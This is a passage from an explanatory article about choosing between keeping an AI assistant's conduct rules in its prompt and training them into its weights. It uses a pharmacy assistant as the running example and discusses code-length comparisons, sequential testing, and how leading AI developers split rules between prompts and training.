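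*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* reports no experiment on this sequence, which could reject good rules. A rule may fail as text because the list is too long, even though a trained model would follow it. The pharmacy can reduce this problem by testing a doubtful rule alone in the prompt, since a teacher model would also read it alone. A rule that works as text may still fail in the weights, as happened with the models that could recite a changed fact but not reason from it.

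*Distill Skills into Weights, Not Prompts* (2026) builds a similar test into training. Its method, SKALD, links each training problem to one of 1,926 short skills. Before training, it compares the model's answers with and without the skill. If the skill doesn't improve the answer, SKALD leaves that case out of the distillation, so that a skill that doesn't help as text doesn't shape the weights. For the pharmacy, this would mean dropping every practice conversation in which line 17 didn't improve the answer.

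### Measuring both in bits

A company that has tried both options still needs a fair way to compare them. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, use *code length*, the number of bits needed to record an outcome given the model's probability for it:

code length = −log₂ *p*(outcome)

Suppose the right reply is to ask for the child's weight. The original assistant asks with probability 0.20, a loss of 2.32 bits. With the rule in its prompt, it asks with probability 0.80, a loss of 0.32 bits, so the prompt saves 2.00 bits. With the rule trained into its weights instead, it asks with probability 0.65, a loss of 0.62 bits, so training saves 1.70 bits. The prompt therefore saves 0.30 bits more per question than training.

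Chlon and Huang prove that the average saving, for text in the prompt and for training alike, splits into three parts:

saving = information stored + prior repair − decoding loss

*Information stored* is how much the prompt or the weights contain about the question. *Prior repair* is the benefit of correcting the model's general expectations, such as what form an answer should take. Even an irrelevant example can provide this benefit. *Decoding loss* is how far the model's answer falls short of the best answer it could give from the stored information.

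When the rules fit in the context window, the prompt loses no information. Training on the same material can then beat the prompt by at most the prompt's decoding loss, which is the loss from the model failing to use rules it has already read. Training has less to fix in models that follow their prompts better, which plausibly explains why training often beat the prompt on small models and why Fang and colleagues saw the gap shrink as models grew.

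Training can use more material than fits in a prompt. Chlon and Huang trained a very small transformer that could read only its last 8 examples, and fine-tuning overtook in-context learning once there were 128 examples. A 40-line rule list fits easily into any current model's context window, but years of customer conversations might not.

One test for choosing between the prompted model and the trained model works like a series of bets. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and, before each new question, bets part of it that the prompted model will have the shorter code length. The stake grows when the prompted model does better and shrinks when it does worse. If the prompted model isn't better on average, the stake has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching 40. The tester also runs a second series of bets in favour of the trained model, and stops when either stake reaches 40.

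With this test, the results can be checked every day and the experiment stopped at the first good one, which would produce false positives with an ordinary significance test. For GPT-2, the test picked the better option in 61,948 of 64,000 runs and the worse one in 4.

The researchers tested the method on GPT-2, tables of data, airflow simulations and 3D images, but not on rules about conduct. A model can also get a shorter code length by giving better-judged probabilities, which aren't always what an operator needs. On one dataset, the model that did better on the test had slightly less accurate labels than its rival. An average over all questions can hide a rare, dangerous failure, so the pharmacy would have to run the test separately on cases such as children with kidney disease.

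### How the leading companies split the work

Anthropic and OpenAI each train some of their rules into the weights and keep others in the prompt. Anthropic trained Claude models on its constitution, whose values are meant to hold in every product, but put a short-lived 100-word limit only in Claude Code's prompt. OpenAI trained its safety policies into its o-series models but put an instruction against goblins in Codex's prompt.

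Details that change with each product stay in the prompt even when the model has had plenty of practice with them. According to Anthropic's price list, a request using tools adds a 286-token system prompt on Opus 5.5, 325 tokens for a tool that runs commands, and about 4,500 for the set of tools that operates a computer. The definitions in the August 2026 version of that set differ from those in the earlier versions it replaced. A model could memorize one version in training, but it can tell which version it has from the definition in the prompt.

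The companies' reasons for the split only partly apply to the pharmacy. A frontier developer trains a new model every few months anyway, so adding a rule costs it little. It also serves many customers who write their own system prompts, and a value that existed only in the developer's prompt would be missing from their products. The pharmacy controls every prompt its assistant uses and would have to pay for each training run itself. Its best candidates for training are rules that must hold in services nobody has set up yet, because a new service can launch without the list, as the text-message line did.
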